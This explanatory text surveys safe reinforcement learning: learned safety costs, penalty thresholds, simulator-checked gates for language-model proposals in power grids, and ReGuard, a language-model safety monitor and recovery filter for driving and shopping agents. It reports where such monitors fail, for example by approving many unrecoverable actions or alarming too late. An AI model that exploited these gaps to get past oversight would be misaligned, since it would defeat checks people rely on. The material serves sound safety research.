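RLSF gives every state the label of its whole segment and trains a classifier on individual states. The more obvious method is to multiply the estimated probabilities that each state is safe and compare the product with the evaluator's answer, but in long runs the product shrinks towards 0 and makes training unstable. With RLSF's labels, an unsafe state is always labelled correctly, while a safe state gets mixed labels because it occurs in both safe and unsafe segments. RLSF therefore assigns a cost of 1 to a state if it appears more often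 in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

Suppose the evaluator labels whole runs of the toy vehicle, and four of them pass through d = 26, v = 6. This state is safe, because the vehicle has 26 metres and needs only 15. But if three of the four runs end in a crash, RLSF gives the state a cost of 1. Chirra and colleagues prove that with enough feedback, the only errors are safe states labelled as unsafe, so a policy that meets its budget under the learned cost also meets it under the true one. Labelling shorter segments reduces the error, but only labelling every state separately is certain to eliminate it.

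One of these errors would help a filter. Every run through d = 14, v = 6 ends in a crash, so RLSF gives this state a cost of 1 as well. In the proof, that cost is an overestimate because the vehicle has not yet hit anything. An evaluator labelling single states would probably call it safe, since the wall is still 14 metres away. Labels for whole runs therefore contain information about unrecoverable states, but they mix it with the mistakes of whichever policy the evaluator watched.

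In seven of 11 simulated tasks, RLSF earned about 80% or more of the reward earned by the best policy trained with the true cost. In one comparison it needed only about 1,950 queries, because it requests feedback only on runs that contain enough new states. A cost learned with a simple robot that can only turn and move forwards or backwards could be used to train a four-legged one without new feedback. But the hardest navigation tasks and the driving tasks required a label for every state. The navigation tasks needed this because the obstacles were small and contact with them was brief. In the driving tasks, the untrained policy drove so badly that the evaluator would have labelled every longer segment unsafe. The evaluator was also a script with access to the true cost, so these experiments do not show how well the method handles people's mistakes.

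Comparing two runs is often easier than judging one. In *preference learning*, a person chooses the safer of two runs, and the algorithm finds costs that explain the choices. The standard Bradley-Terry model assumes that

probability of preferring run 1 = 1/(1 + exp(C₁ − C₂)),

where C₁ and C₂ are the total costs of the runs. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that this model learns the order of the costs but can badly misjudge their size, and a budget on average cost depends on the size.

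For example, four runs could have true costs of 5, 10, 15 and 90, with a budget of 20. Their average is 30, which is 10 over budget. A model that sets the boundary between safe and unsafe runs at 0 might learn costs of −1.5, −1, −0.5 and +1. It ranks all four correctly and labels only the last one unsafe, but the learned costs don't reflect how much worse the last run is. Their average is −0.5, so the policy appears to be within budget. Li and colleagues note that true costs often have such extreme values, because one collision tends to lead to more.

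Their method, PbCRL, also uses labels that mark each run as safe or unsafe, and it pushes the learned cost of every unsafe run above a positive number δ instead of just above 0. If δ raised the last run's cost in the example from 1 to 4, the average would become +0.25 and reveal the violation. Later in training, PbCRL adjusts δ until the model predicts violations as often as they appear in the labels. It also rewards the model for giving different runs clearly different costs, which helps the policy learn.

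The table shows the average true cost on three navigation tasks, with the reward in brackets.

| Task and cost limit | True cost known | PbCRL | Standard preference model | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) |

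The standard model underestimated danger, and RLSF overestimated it so much that the robot achieved very little. PbCRL came close to the policy that knew the true cost. RLSF probably did poorly because of the labels it received. Li and colleagues attribute the result to learning from segments. In RLSF's original experiments, where every state had a label, it scored 24.7 on a similar task, compared with 26.2 for the best policy that knew the true cost.

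PbCRL depends on a good starting value for δ. On the Goal and Push tasks, δ = 1 worked best, δ = 0.1 was too weak to correct the problem, and δ = 2 made the policy too cautious. The method also assumes that people never contradict themselves or make mistakes. It falls short for a filter because it learns the total cost of a run, while a monitor has to identify the states from which the agent can still recover.

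### Constraints in words

All the costs described so far fix the constraint during training, so a new constraint requires training a new filter. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a filter that receives the constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the wine bottle", while the robot is running. The same scene can then have different safety scores under different instructions.

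The filter takes two camera images, the position of the robot's arm and the sentence. A pretrained robot-control model, π₀.₅, combines them into one list of numbers. A critic and a recovery policy learn from this list using the discounted safety equation, with γ raised from 0.5 to 0.99 during training. The margin is the smallest distance between the arm, including anything it holds, and any object the sentence forbids, minus a small safety distance. Adding the constraint to the robot's instructions instead had little effect. In one example, a robot told not to hit or grasp anything still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box.

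In the first task, the robot had to move a block without touching certain objects. The filter reduced collisions from 76% of runs to 46%, but the success rate also fell, from 100% to 40%. When the robot had to wipe a table, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, and the share of dirt it removed fell from 62% to 6%. The filter worked better when the robot had to stack three blocks in a given order. The test always put a wrong block nearest, so the robot never picked them up in the right order without the filter, but it did in 80% of runs with it.

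Poor vision explains only some of the failures. A version that received the exact positions of all objects had the same collision rate in the block-moving task, 46%. In the wiping task, its collision rate was 48%, compared with 18% for separate filters for each forbidden object that received the same information. Training a single filter on all the constraints can therefore make it worse at each of them, although the single filter was better than the separate ones at keeping the blocks in order.

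Tabbara and colleagues tested whether the filter responds to the wording of the constraint by putting two objects in each scene, naming one in the constraint, and steering the robot towards each in turn. In the block-moving task, the robot touched the permitted object in 74% of runs and the forbidden one in 26%. With objects absent from the filter's training, these figures were 60% and 52%, so the instruction had lost most of its effect. In the wiping task, the figures rose from 56% and 38% to 70% and 56% with unfamiliar objects, so the difference between them shrank less.

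The filter transferred better to new colours. With three blocks, two of them in new colours, the order was still right in 82% of runs, compared with 72% when the shapes were new as well and 62% when two objects had the same colour and only the word for the shape distinguished them. With four blocks, new colours reduced the figure from 64% to 44%. These objects were new to the filter, but π₀.₅'s own training data probably included similar ones. The constraints were also all of the same two types, avoiding an object or approaching one.

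A filter for arbitrary instructions would need a margin for each one. Tabbara and colleagues took their distances from the simulator, even for the filter that used only images. They point out that many failures in handling objects, such as spilling a liquid or putting something heavy on a fragile surface, have no natural distance. A model that understands images and text could judge these failures instead, so they tested eleven such models on 500 images, half of which showed a violation. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56% of the failures and 95% of the safe images. Several others labelled almost every image safe. Stronger models have come out since, so better results may already be possible.

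Even a perfect judge of this kind would give only a yes or no. The filter could count yes as a margin of −1 and no as +1. For the vehicle at d = 14, v = 6, the safety equation gives braking a score of 1 − 2γ⁴, or −0.31 at γ = 0.9. This is still a 0/1 cost, and the score turns positive when the crash is far enough away. Asking the models which of two images is safer would give a finer ranking, but we still would not know whether either image shows a failure. The best model also picked the safer image only 65% of the time.

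### Several constraints at once

A filter that must respect several constraints can use the smallest margin, as Tabbara and colleagues do when a sentence forbids two objects. The smallest margin is at least 0 exactly when every margin is. Adding the margins would again let a large clearance from one object offset a collision with another. Measuring one margin in centimetres and another in metres doesn't change the failure set, but when training uses discounting, it can change which unrecoverable states look safe.

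Filters trained separately for each constraint can miss a conflict between constraints, even when their outputs are combined. Suppose the toy vehicle has a wall ahead and a truck close behind. Braking would avoid the wall and accelerating would avoid the truck, so each filter classifies the state as safe. If no action avoids both, only a value function trained on the smallest margin can detect the danger. Tabbara and colleagues saw a similar problem when two forbidden objects stood close together and the arm avoided one by hitting the other.

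The smallest margin is less useful once a violation has occurred. If recovery takes several steps, every available action leads to another state in violation, so a monitor that accepts only safe states will reject every action. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated power grid where some lines are already overloaded. A language model proposes a change, and a gate tests it on a copy of the simulator before accepting or rejecting it. If the gate rejects a proposal, the model can make another, with up to three proposals per step for eight steps.

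SiLR accepts a step if it overloads no new line and makes no existing overload worse. It compares the lines one by one, without combining them into a total. Zhou and colleagues prove that no score assigned to each state can replace this comparison. Suppose line A is overloaded by 20 units in one state, and lines A and B are overloaded by 9 units each in another. SiLR rejects a move from the first state to the second because it overloads B, and rejects the reverse move because it raises the overload on A from 9 to 20. But under any score, one state is at least as good as the other, so a gate that accepts every step with an equal or better score will accept at least one of these moves.

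When B becomes overloaded, the total overload falls from 20 to 18 and the worst overload falls from 20 to 9, so a gate based on either measure accepts the move. A gate that counts overloaded lines before comparing totals accepts the opposite move. Giving the gate more tolerance does not help, because that only lets it accept more moves.

The proof applies only to single numbers attached to states. A single number attached to a *step* can express SiLR's rule exactly. If we calculate how much the step raises each line's overload and take the largest result, the rule accepts the step if and only if that number is at most 0. The proof also doesn't affect a filter that only has to prevent a first violation, because the sign of the smallest margin is enough for that.

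The tests used Qwen3-14B as the language model. The table shows how often it ended all violations under different gates, first in 21 runs on three scenarios and then in 120 runs on all 24.

| Steps the gate accepts | Three scenarios | All 24 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that end every overload | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| Those that raise the total by at most 5% | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| Those that overload no new line | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
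| Those that also worsen no existing overload | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

The gate based on the total often accepted an early step that looked like an improvement but led to a state from which the model made no further progress. In one such scenario, an optimisation program could still end the grid's violations from that state. Without a gate, the model recovered in only 1 of the 21 runs.

Forbidding new overloads produced most of the gain in recovery, but the rule against worsening existing ones mattered more for preventing damage. Zhou and colleagues listed 42,410 unsafe actions in states where both line loads and voltages were outside their limits. The gate that forbids only new violations would have accepted 63% of these actions, four gates based on a single score would have accepted 41% to 54%, and SiLR's rule would have accepted none. The list came from a systematic search, so these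 percentages do not measure how often an agent would propose such actions.

Whether SiLR's rule is right depends on the problem. Someone with two overdrafts might only be able to clear the expensive one by increasing the cheap one for a day, which this rule would forbid. Zhou and colleagues checked 689 recoverable grid states with both kinds of violation and found a permitted route to recovery in every one, but other problems may not have such a route. In practice, the gate lets each overload grow by up to 5% per step to allow for coarse controls, which permits an increase of about 48% over eight steps.

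The guarantee also requires a simulator that predicts every step exactly and that an attacker cannot alter. With such a simulator, no additional power line becomes overloaded even if an attacker controls everything the language model reads. A power grid operator may have one, but an agent that sends emails does not. The gate also cannot make the agent propose good steps. In a second simulation, of batteries in buildings, one model stalled in 5 of 15 runs, even though the gate accepted all of its proposals in the scenario where it stalled.

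Zhou and colleagues also used the comparison as a training reward. This reward is also a single number, calculated from the change on each line. For each accepted step that leaves some violations, it adds credit for ending overloads and reducing the remaining ones, and subtracts a penalty for the overload that worsened most. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on nine difficult scenarios and then removed the gate. The model recovered in 84% of runs, compared with 78% before training. When the reward only counted ended overloads, the rate fell to 67%. The improvement from 78% to 84% is within the margin of error, but on 15 new scenarios the trained model recovered in 14 and the untrained one in 9.

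## How large must the cost of a violation be?

When a single reward covers both the task and safety, the penalty for a violation must outweigh anything the agent could gain by failing. If the world is predictable and failures come within a limited time, some finite penalty is always large enough, though it can be thousands of times larger than the reward for one step.

A small penalty is enough to make the vehicle brake at d = 3, v = 3. Without a penalty, braking earns 2.9, while holding speed earns 3 and crashes the vehicle on the second step. If the agent receives a penalty p when it reaches the crashed state, holding speed earns 3 − 0.81p at γ = 0.9, so the agent brakes when p is above about 0.12.

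### Why a finite penalty is enough

Massiani and colleagues prove that a threshold penalty p* exists for every deterministic system in which unrecoverable states lead to failure within some fixed number of steps n. When the penalty is above p*, every optimal policy that starts in the safe set stays there and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. They call a value function with this property a *safe value function*.

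The proof compares the best that can happen outside the safe set with the worst that can happen inside it. Suppose an agent takes an action that leaves the safe set. It earns at most r_out on that step and at most r_max on each later step until it fails. It then pays the penalty, which still counts for at least γⁿ of its full size. If the agent stays inside, it earns at least r_in on that step and can then collect at least V_min, the lowest value of any safe state under the best safe policy. Leaving is therefore the worse choice whenever

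r_out + γ[r_max(1 − γⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − γⁿp] < r_in + γV_min.

The left-hand side falls without limit as p grows, and the right-hand side does not contain p at all. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = [r_max(1 − γⁿ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_min] / γⁿ.

Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory. A safe policy never incurs it, so the ranking of safe policies by reward stays the same.

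The table gives the threshold when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the lowest safe value is 0.

| Discount factor | Failure comes within | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 23 |
| 0.9 | 50 steps | 2,150 |
| 0.99 | 10 steps | 13 |
| 0.99 | 50 steps | 68 |

The formula usually gives a larger cost than necessary, because it assumes the best rewards outside the safe set and the worst inside. If the toy vehicle has a top speed of 6, an unrecoverable state leads to a crash within 5 steps, and the formula gives 59. But as we saw, 0.12 is enough at d = 3, v = 3.

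Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) independently derive a similar threshold in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. Their agent stays in the failure state and receives a penalty of C on every later step, so C must exceed (r_max − r_min)/γⁿ − r_max. At γ = 0.9 and 10 steps, this is 1.87 per step, or about 19 in total, which is close to the 23 in the table.

### What raises the threshold

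The more heavily an agent discounts the future, the larger the penalty must be to deter a failure that develops slowly. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a penalty 50 steps away counts for only 0.5% of its size, so it has to be about 200 times larger to have the same effect as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, it counts for 61%.

Looking further ahead can also raise the threshold. In an example from Massiani and colleagues, a robot on a shelf loses one point per second until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it earns one point per second while it falls, and then it breaks. If the fall takes 1 second and crossing the shelf takes 5, their formula for this robot gives a threshold of 59 when rewards are discounted by a factor of e every 0.2 seconds. The threshold drops to 4.3 when they are discounted by that factor every 2 seconds, but rises to 5.9 at every 100 seconds.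 A far-sighted robot gives nearly full weight to the 5 points it loses by crossing, which makes the fall more attractive.

A designer who can recognise some unrecoverable states can also reduce n by penalising the agent when it enters them. In the table, moving the penalty from step 50 to step 10 lowers the threshold from 2,150 to 23 at γ = 0.9. *RECREG* (2026), a method for training a recovery policy, removes the effect of delay by discounting only in unsafe states. The total cost is then proportional to the probability of ever failing, whether the failure comes after 5 steps or 500.

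The threshold also depends on the task reward. Using γ = 0.6, Massiani and colleagues computed thresholds for a simulated satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range.

| Task reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | any positive number |
| 1 at the target orbit, 0 elsewhere | any positive number |
| 1 whenever the satellite is near the target height, at any speed | 111 |
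| −1 for high speed, and a cost for using the thruster | 136 |

Satellites also receive the reward for height when they pass through the target height on their way to a crash. The penalties for speed and thrust are large in some safe states, so failing can result in a smaller penalty than recovering.

The first row describes training a filter. A recovery policy ignores the task, so its reward is 0 apart from the penalty, and doubling the penalty doubles every score without changing which action is best. The value is also negative exactly where failure is unavoidable, so a monitor can use 0 as its threshold. When the reward also penalized speed and thrust, the satellite's value function separated safe from unsafe states only if the threshold lay between −4.54 and −4.53. A designer who wants the task's value function to also serve as a monitor would have to find that narrow range.

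### When some risk is allowed or unavoidable

The theorem covers only a risk budget of zero. If the designer accepts some risk, there may be no penalty that reliably produces the right policy. Massiani and colleagues show this with an example that has one safe state and one failure state. The agent leaves the safe state with probability θ. The discount factor is 0.1, so the expected reward for leaving and the expected risk are both 0.1θ. With a risk budget of 0.01, the best choice is θ = 0.1.

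A penalty p, which arrives one step after the reward, changes the agent's score to

0.1θ − 0.01θp.

If p is below 10, the agent does best by always leaving, and if p is above 10, by never leaving. At exactly 10, every θ scores 0. The correct policy is then optimal, but so are the policy that always fails and the one that never does, so the learner can't use the score to choose between them. The Lagrangian multiplier for the toy vehicle kept crossing 0.1 for the same reason, since braking and crashing score equally at that value.

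Random dynamics can make it impossible to eliminate risk. Massiani and colleagues expect their result to still hold if there are states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the disturbances do. The icy road has such states because the vehicle slides at most one extra metre per step. If no such states exist, they expect penalties to harm performance on the task.

For example, suppose a delivery vehicle can take a fast route worth 1 point with a crash probability of 0.002, take a slow route worth 0.9 points with a crash probability of 0.001, or stay parked. It takes the fast route if the penalty for a crash is below 100 points, takes the slow route if the penalty is between 100 and 900, and stays parked if the penalty is above 900. The penalty now determines how much risk the vehicle takes, so raising it is no longer harmless.

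Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, therefore define a safe policy as one that makes failure as unlikely as possible. They study tasks in which every run eventually ends, either safely or in failure, and do not discount rewards. A large enough penalty is

(r_max − r_min) × D/C.

D is the longest expected length of a run. C is the smallest nonzero difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. If rewards span 1 point and runs last up to 20 steps, the penalty is 20 when the agent's choice fully determines whether the run ends safely. If two policies differ by only one percentage point in their probability of failure, the penalty rises to 2,000, because the agent incurs it so rarely that it has to be much larger each time. By this definition, the delivery vehicle should stay parked.

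Some popular algorithms deliberately add randomness. Soft actor-critic, for instance, rewards a policy for varying its actions, and a *temperature* α sets the size of that reward. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), so every action has some chance of being chosen. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, therefore find that no finite penalty makes such a policy perfectly safe. If the Q-value of an unsafe action is 5 lower than that of the only alternative, the agent still takes the unsafe action 0.7% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 27% of the time at a temperature of 5. If the penalty exceeds a certain finite size, however, the policy's *most likely* action is always safe. Engineers often use only that action after training, which restores the guarantee of safety.

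### Why not use a million?

In theory, a designer who doesn't know the threshold could simply choose a huge penalty. In practice, this makes learning harder.

A large penalty can make it harder for a neural network to learn the task, because the network usually learns values by reducing its squared errors. If a crash is worth −2,150 and the network's estimate is off by 10%, the squared error is about 46,000, whereas an error of 1 point in the value of a task action contributes 1. Training then mostly corrects the crash estimates, and the network learns little about the task. The proof also assumes that values inside and outside the safe set are independent, which isn't true of a neural network. Lowering the network's estimate for one state tends to lower it for similar states, including safe ones just across the boundary. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees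 safety in this case.

A large cost can also discourage exploration, because an agent that is penalized heavily for its early mistakes may stop trying anything. The benchmark *HASARD* (2025) tested agents that learn from images, in a setting where a violation either ended the run at a large cost or set the agent back, for example by making it drop all the weapons it had collected. PPOCost and PPOLag, which were also in the CRAX comparison, became so cautious that they earned almost no reward. The exception was a task that required climbing down a cave, which PPOLag learned to do without falling.

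Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty from 0 to 5 in a small grid world with a lava pit. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, and large ones slowed learning. Thomas and colleagues found the same trade-off with simulated robots, where a larger penalty reduced violations but the robots took longer to learn to earn reward.

It therefore makes sense to use the smallest penalty that works, which an algorithm can estimate during training. Thomas and colleagues' method tracks the highest and lowest rewards seen so far and inserts them into their formula. It learns a model of the robot and looks 10 steps ahead with γ = 0.99, so 1/γⁿ is only 1.1 and the penalty stays moderate. On four simulated robots, the method earned rewards similar to or higher than those of Recovery RL, SQRL and a Lagrangian method, with a fraction of the violations. The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect,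 though, because the learned model also makes training more efficient.

*ROSARL*'s algorithm needs no model. Its penalty is the difference between the highest and lowest values that the agent has estimated so far, so it grows if failures drive the estimates down. On a navigation task where any collision ended the run, the algorithm failed far less often than CPO and a Lagrangian method with budgets of 0, though it earned less reward. It does not use C, which is hard to measure, so the formula's guarantee does not apply to the algorithm.

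Lagrangian multipliers also adapt the penalty, but they still require tuning a weight that Recovery RL doesn't have. Thomas and colleagues tried weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for their Lagrangian comparison, and 1,000 worked best on two of the robots and 1 on the other two.

### Ending the run as a hidden penalty

Many training programs end a run at the first violation and count all later rewards as 0. If rewards are positive, the agent loses whatever it would have earned by continuing, which acts as a penalty of that size. An agent that earns 1 point per step at γ = 0.99 loses a discounted total of 100 points.

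Designers rely on this effect, sometimes without any other penalty. In Daneshmand and colleagues' experiments with the four-legged Go1 robot, the reward never drops below 0 and a fall carries no extra penalty, so the only incentive to stay upright is the reward the robot would lose by falling.

Ending a run at a violation imposes a hidden penalty, which is only as large as the reward the agent could still have earned. For the toy vehicle at d = 3, v = 3, this penalty is zero because a vehicle that has reached the wall has no metres left to cover. The vehicle therefore still crashes to gain the tenth of a point.

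A common remedy is an *alive bonus*, a constant reward for every step without a failure. At γ = 0.9, a bonus of b per step forever is worth 10b, so a bonus of just over 0.012 has the same effect on the vehicle as the penalty of 0.12. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, that when violations can end a run, adding a constant to the reward is equivalent to a fixed Lagrangian multiplier on the probability of survival. Thomas and colleagues removed the alive bonus from three of their tasks so that the task reward would not implicitly contain a safety objective.

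When rewards are negative, the hidden penalty for failing becomes a bonus. Suppose the designer subtracts 1 point per step to make the toy vehicle hurry, and keeps subtracting it after the vehicle has stopped. Braking now returns 2.9 − 10 = −7.1. Accelerating straight into the wall returns 3 − 1 = 2, because the crash ends the deductions. The penalty needed to prevent a crash rises from 0.12 to just over 10.

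*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this *termination bias*. The opposite, *survival bias*, occurs in tasks that are supposed to end, where an agent given positive rewards may put off finishing to keep collecting them. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that differ only in whether each step earns +1 or −1, which exposes algorithms with either bias.

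Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State*, measured the effect on a simulated double pendulum that an agent had to keep upright. Kobayashi shifted every reward by a constant to make them all positive or all negative. This would not change which policy is best if every run had the same length. However, with the usual value of 0 after the end of a run, the average score was 5,501 with positive rewards and 36 with negative ones. When Kobayashi deliberately underestimated that value, whatever the sign of the rewards, the scores were 8,003 and 6,020 respectively, although they varied widely between the 12 training runs.

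The same problem affects a softer method called Constraints as Terminations. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) explains that a violation under this method gives the agent a probability δ of losing all later reward, and δ grows with the severity of the violation. The training program also multiplies the current reward by 1 − δ. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for its task in one step but loses 3 for jerky movement, for a total of −2. A violation with δ = 0.5 raises the total to −1, and one with δ = 1 raises it to 0. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) avoids this by making every reward term non-negative. The robot earns a bonus for smooth movement instead of losing points for jerky movement, so a violation can only lower its return.

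## How is such a filter trained for a language-model agent?

A language model already scores every word it could write next. Reinforcement learning can turn these scores into safety values, so that one network serves as both the monitor and the recovery policy. Pandya and colleagues used the discounted safety equation to train such a filter, ReGuard, for the driving and shopping simulations from earlier sections. The new problems are how to treat text as states and actions, and how to keep the model writing sensible text while it learns to be safe.

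### From word scores to safety values

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. From the text so far, a model computes a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary. It normally converts the logits into probabilities proportional to exp(logit) and samples the next token from them. ReGuard starts from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta with about a billion parameters and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

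ReGuard keeps this network but uses each token's logit as that token's safety Q-value. The state is the text that the agent has read and written, and an action is a single token. A negative logit means that failure is unavoidable once the agent has written that token.

The margin depends on the actual state of the environment. In the driving task, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and in the shopping task, it is the budget minus the cart total. ReGuard takes only text as input, but a simulator supplies the true margin during training.

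Writing a token does not move the car. The world changes only when the command is complete, which the model marks with a special end-of-sequence token. Training therefore applies the discounted safety equation to the end-of-sequence token, with the new margin and γ = 0.99. For every other token the margin has not changed and γ is 1, so the token's score moves towards

min{ present margin, highest score among the next tokens }.

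Suppose the toy vehicle takes commands in words. Without discounting, at d = 3, v = 3, ending the command after "brake" scores 0 and ending it after "hold speed" scores −3. The word "hold" also scores −3 if "speed" is the only word that can follow it. If "hold back" were also a valid command, meaning brake, "hold" would score 0, because a partial command gets the score of its best completion.

Discounting every token would make a long command look safer than a short one with the same effect whenever the present is safer than the future. Each discounted update gives some weight to the present margin, so a longer command gives it more weight in total. At γ = 0.99, the 49 tokens before the end of a 50-token command would together give the present margin a weight of 39%.

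In the driving and shopping tasks, however, each command is a single token, either a letter for a steering choice or the number of an item to click on a web page. Only a third task tests this part of the method. In that task, the model advises a human driver in sentences of up to 50 tokens.

ReGuard learns by *double Q-learning*. Ordinary Q-learning updates each score with the highest of several noisy estimates, which is often too high. In a safety filter, such errors make dangerous actions look safe. Double Q-learning reduces them by using one network to choose the best next action and a more slowly updated copy to score it.

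Two full copies of a language model would take up a lot of memory, so ReGuard's two networks share one model with frozen weights. They differ only in small corrections to some of those weights, which ReGuard learns with a method called LoRA. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, so at the size ReGuard uses, correcting a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix takes 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. Training on a single graphics card took 66 hours for driving and 150 hours for shopping.

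### Why the usual penalty would spoil the monitor

A model trained only to maximise a margin tends to end up writing gibberish, because the margin doesn't measure grammar. Chatbot developers usually prevent this by penalising the KL divergence between the new model's token probabilities and the original model's, which keeps the new model's writing close to the original's.

This would make the sign of a safety filter's scores unreliable. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit leaves them unchanged. But the monitor compares each score with zero, so the same shift could make it approve an action that leads to a crash.

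Suppose that at d = 3, v = 3 the original model gives "hold" a logit of 25 and "brake" a logit of 22, so it chooses "hold" 95% of the time. The correct safety scores are −3 for "hold" and 0 for "brake", which reverses the 3-point gap. If training ended halfway between the two gaps, both actions would get the same score. If that score were −1.5, the monitor would reject braking, which is the only action that prevents the crash. If it were 0, the monitor would approve holding.

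ReGuard restricts the choice of tokens instead of changing the training objective. It compares safety scores only among the original model's most likely tokens, added in descending order of probability until their total reaches 90%. The scores keep their meaning, but the recovery policy can choose only tokens that were already plausible under the original model. If the original model gave "hold" a probability of 92%, the set would contain only "hold", and the vehicle would crash. SQRL had a similar weakness because it sampled its candidates from the task policy.

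For whole sentences, the restricted vocabulary was not enough to keep the text coherent. In the advice task, ReGuard therefore combines both sets of scores when it writes, drawing each token with a probability proportional to

exp((original logit + β × safety score) / T).

T is the temperature, here 1. The original logits are typically 20 to 30 and the safety scores are around 0.5 to 1, so β has to be large. Pandya and colleagues set it to 38. If one token's safety score is 0.1 higher than another's, its logit then gains 3.8 relative to the other's, which multiplies its odds against that token by about 45. At β = 0, the formula gives back the original model.

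The safety scores apply to an agent that always writes the safest token. With this blending, the deployed agent instead samples tokens at random, favoring fluent ones as well as safe ones, so the scores may overstate how well its advice will work.

### Driving from a written description

The simulated car moves at a constant 10 metres per second and cannot brake. Every half-second, the agent reads a description of the car's position, its heading and its distances to two round obstacles and the road edges, then steers left, right or straight on. Pandya and colleagues used the reach-avoid version of the safety equation, with the end of the track as the target.

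In the first test, each policy made every decision itself.

| Policy | What it learned from | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal filter, given the exact state | distances in the simulator | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Imitator of the ideal filter | the ideal filter's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | distances in the simulator | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Judge-trained policy | a language model's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
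| GPT-5, minimal thinking | no training on this task | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | no training on this task | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Using only text, ReGuard achieved about nine-tenths of the ideal filter's success rate. The judge-trained policy did much worse. In its training, another language model assessed whether each proposed action would keep the car safe in the future and let it reach the goal. The reward was high if the judge favored "yes".

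This judge's task did require considering the future, but its verdicts were often wrong. The imitator also learned from verdicts on single actions, but its judge could compare each action with the ideal filter's answer, and the imitator drove better than ReGuard. Training on one action at a time can therefore produce a good driver if the labels already reflect the consequences. The 33-percentage-point gap between ReGuard and the judge-trained policy mostly shows the value of measuring real outcomes during training.

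Imitation also took less time to train, with 1 hour for the ideal filter and 16 for the imitator, compared with 66 for ReGuard. But imitation doesn't produce a monitor, and it requires a simulator whose exact state is simple enough to solve for the ideal filter first.

ReGuard's monitor was better at recognizing safe states than at rejecting unsafe actions. The sign of its highest score matched the ideal filter's judgment of which states were still safe with an F1 score of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Pandya and colleagues then tested individual actions by carrying them out and letting ReGuard's own recovery policy take over. ReGuard had approved 99% of the actions from which its policy recovered, but had rejected only 56% of those from which the policy failed to recover.

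44% of the actions that ReGuard could not recover from passed its check. The two results are compatible because ReGuard's scores are close to what the ideal filter could achieve, but its recovery policy is worse than the ideal filter's. Simulating the recovery first would address this usual weakness of value-based monitors.

The untrained models were poor monitors in other ways. GPT-5 approved only 2% of the actions it could have recovered from, so as a filter it would intervene almost constantly. Llama-3.1-70B approved 95% of the recoverable actions but rejected only 5% of the unrecoverable ones.

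### Why next-step labels raise the alarm too late

Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard, without retraining it, as a filter for three open models of different sizes. Each model had its highest success rate with ReGuard, while a good recovery policy hardly helped the next-step classifier in the same comparison. That classifier was a version of Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe text. The original was not trained on driving data, so they trained an equivalent on 200,000 examples, starting from the same small model as ReGuard.

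The dimensions of the track show why its alarms came too late. The car's turning circle has a radius of 12 metres, and each obstacle has a radius of 10. A car heading for the middle of an obstacle has to start turning at least

√(22² − 12²) − 10 = 8.4 metres

before it reaches the edge. But it covers 5 metres between decisions.

| Distance to the obstacle | Distance after going straight | Next-step label for going straight | Can turning now prevent the crash? |
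|---|---|---|---|
| 12 metres | 7 metres | safe | yes |
| 7 metres | 2 metres | safe | no |
| 2 metres | crash | unsafe | no |

A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would raise its first alarm at 2 metres, two decisions after the last chance to prevent the crash, so the recovery policy would take over too late. ReGuard trains on the same kind of crash, but its update rule carries the negative value back to the decision at 12 metres.

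*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) makes the same criticism of many guardrails that check a model's output token by token or step by step.

### Shopping, and when to read the margin

In the shopping task, the agent sees the text of a web page showing a cart of up to 10 items. It can remove at most five items before checkout, when the total must be within a $50 budget.

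This takes some foresight because a removal can lower the total and still be a mistake. Suppose a cart holds items at $40, $40, $30 and $10, and the agent can remove two. If it removes both $40 items, the total falls to $40. If it removes the $10 item first, the total falls from $120 to $110, but the second removal can lower it only to $70, so overspending is unavoidable.

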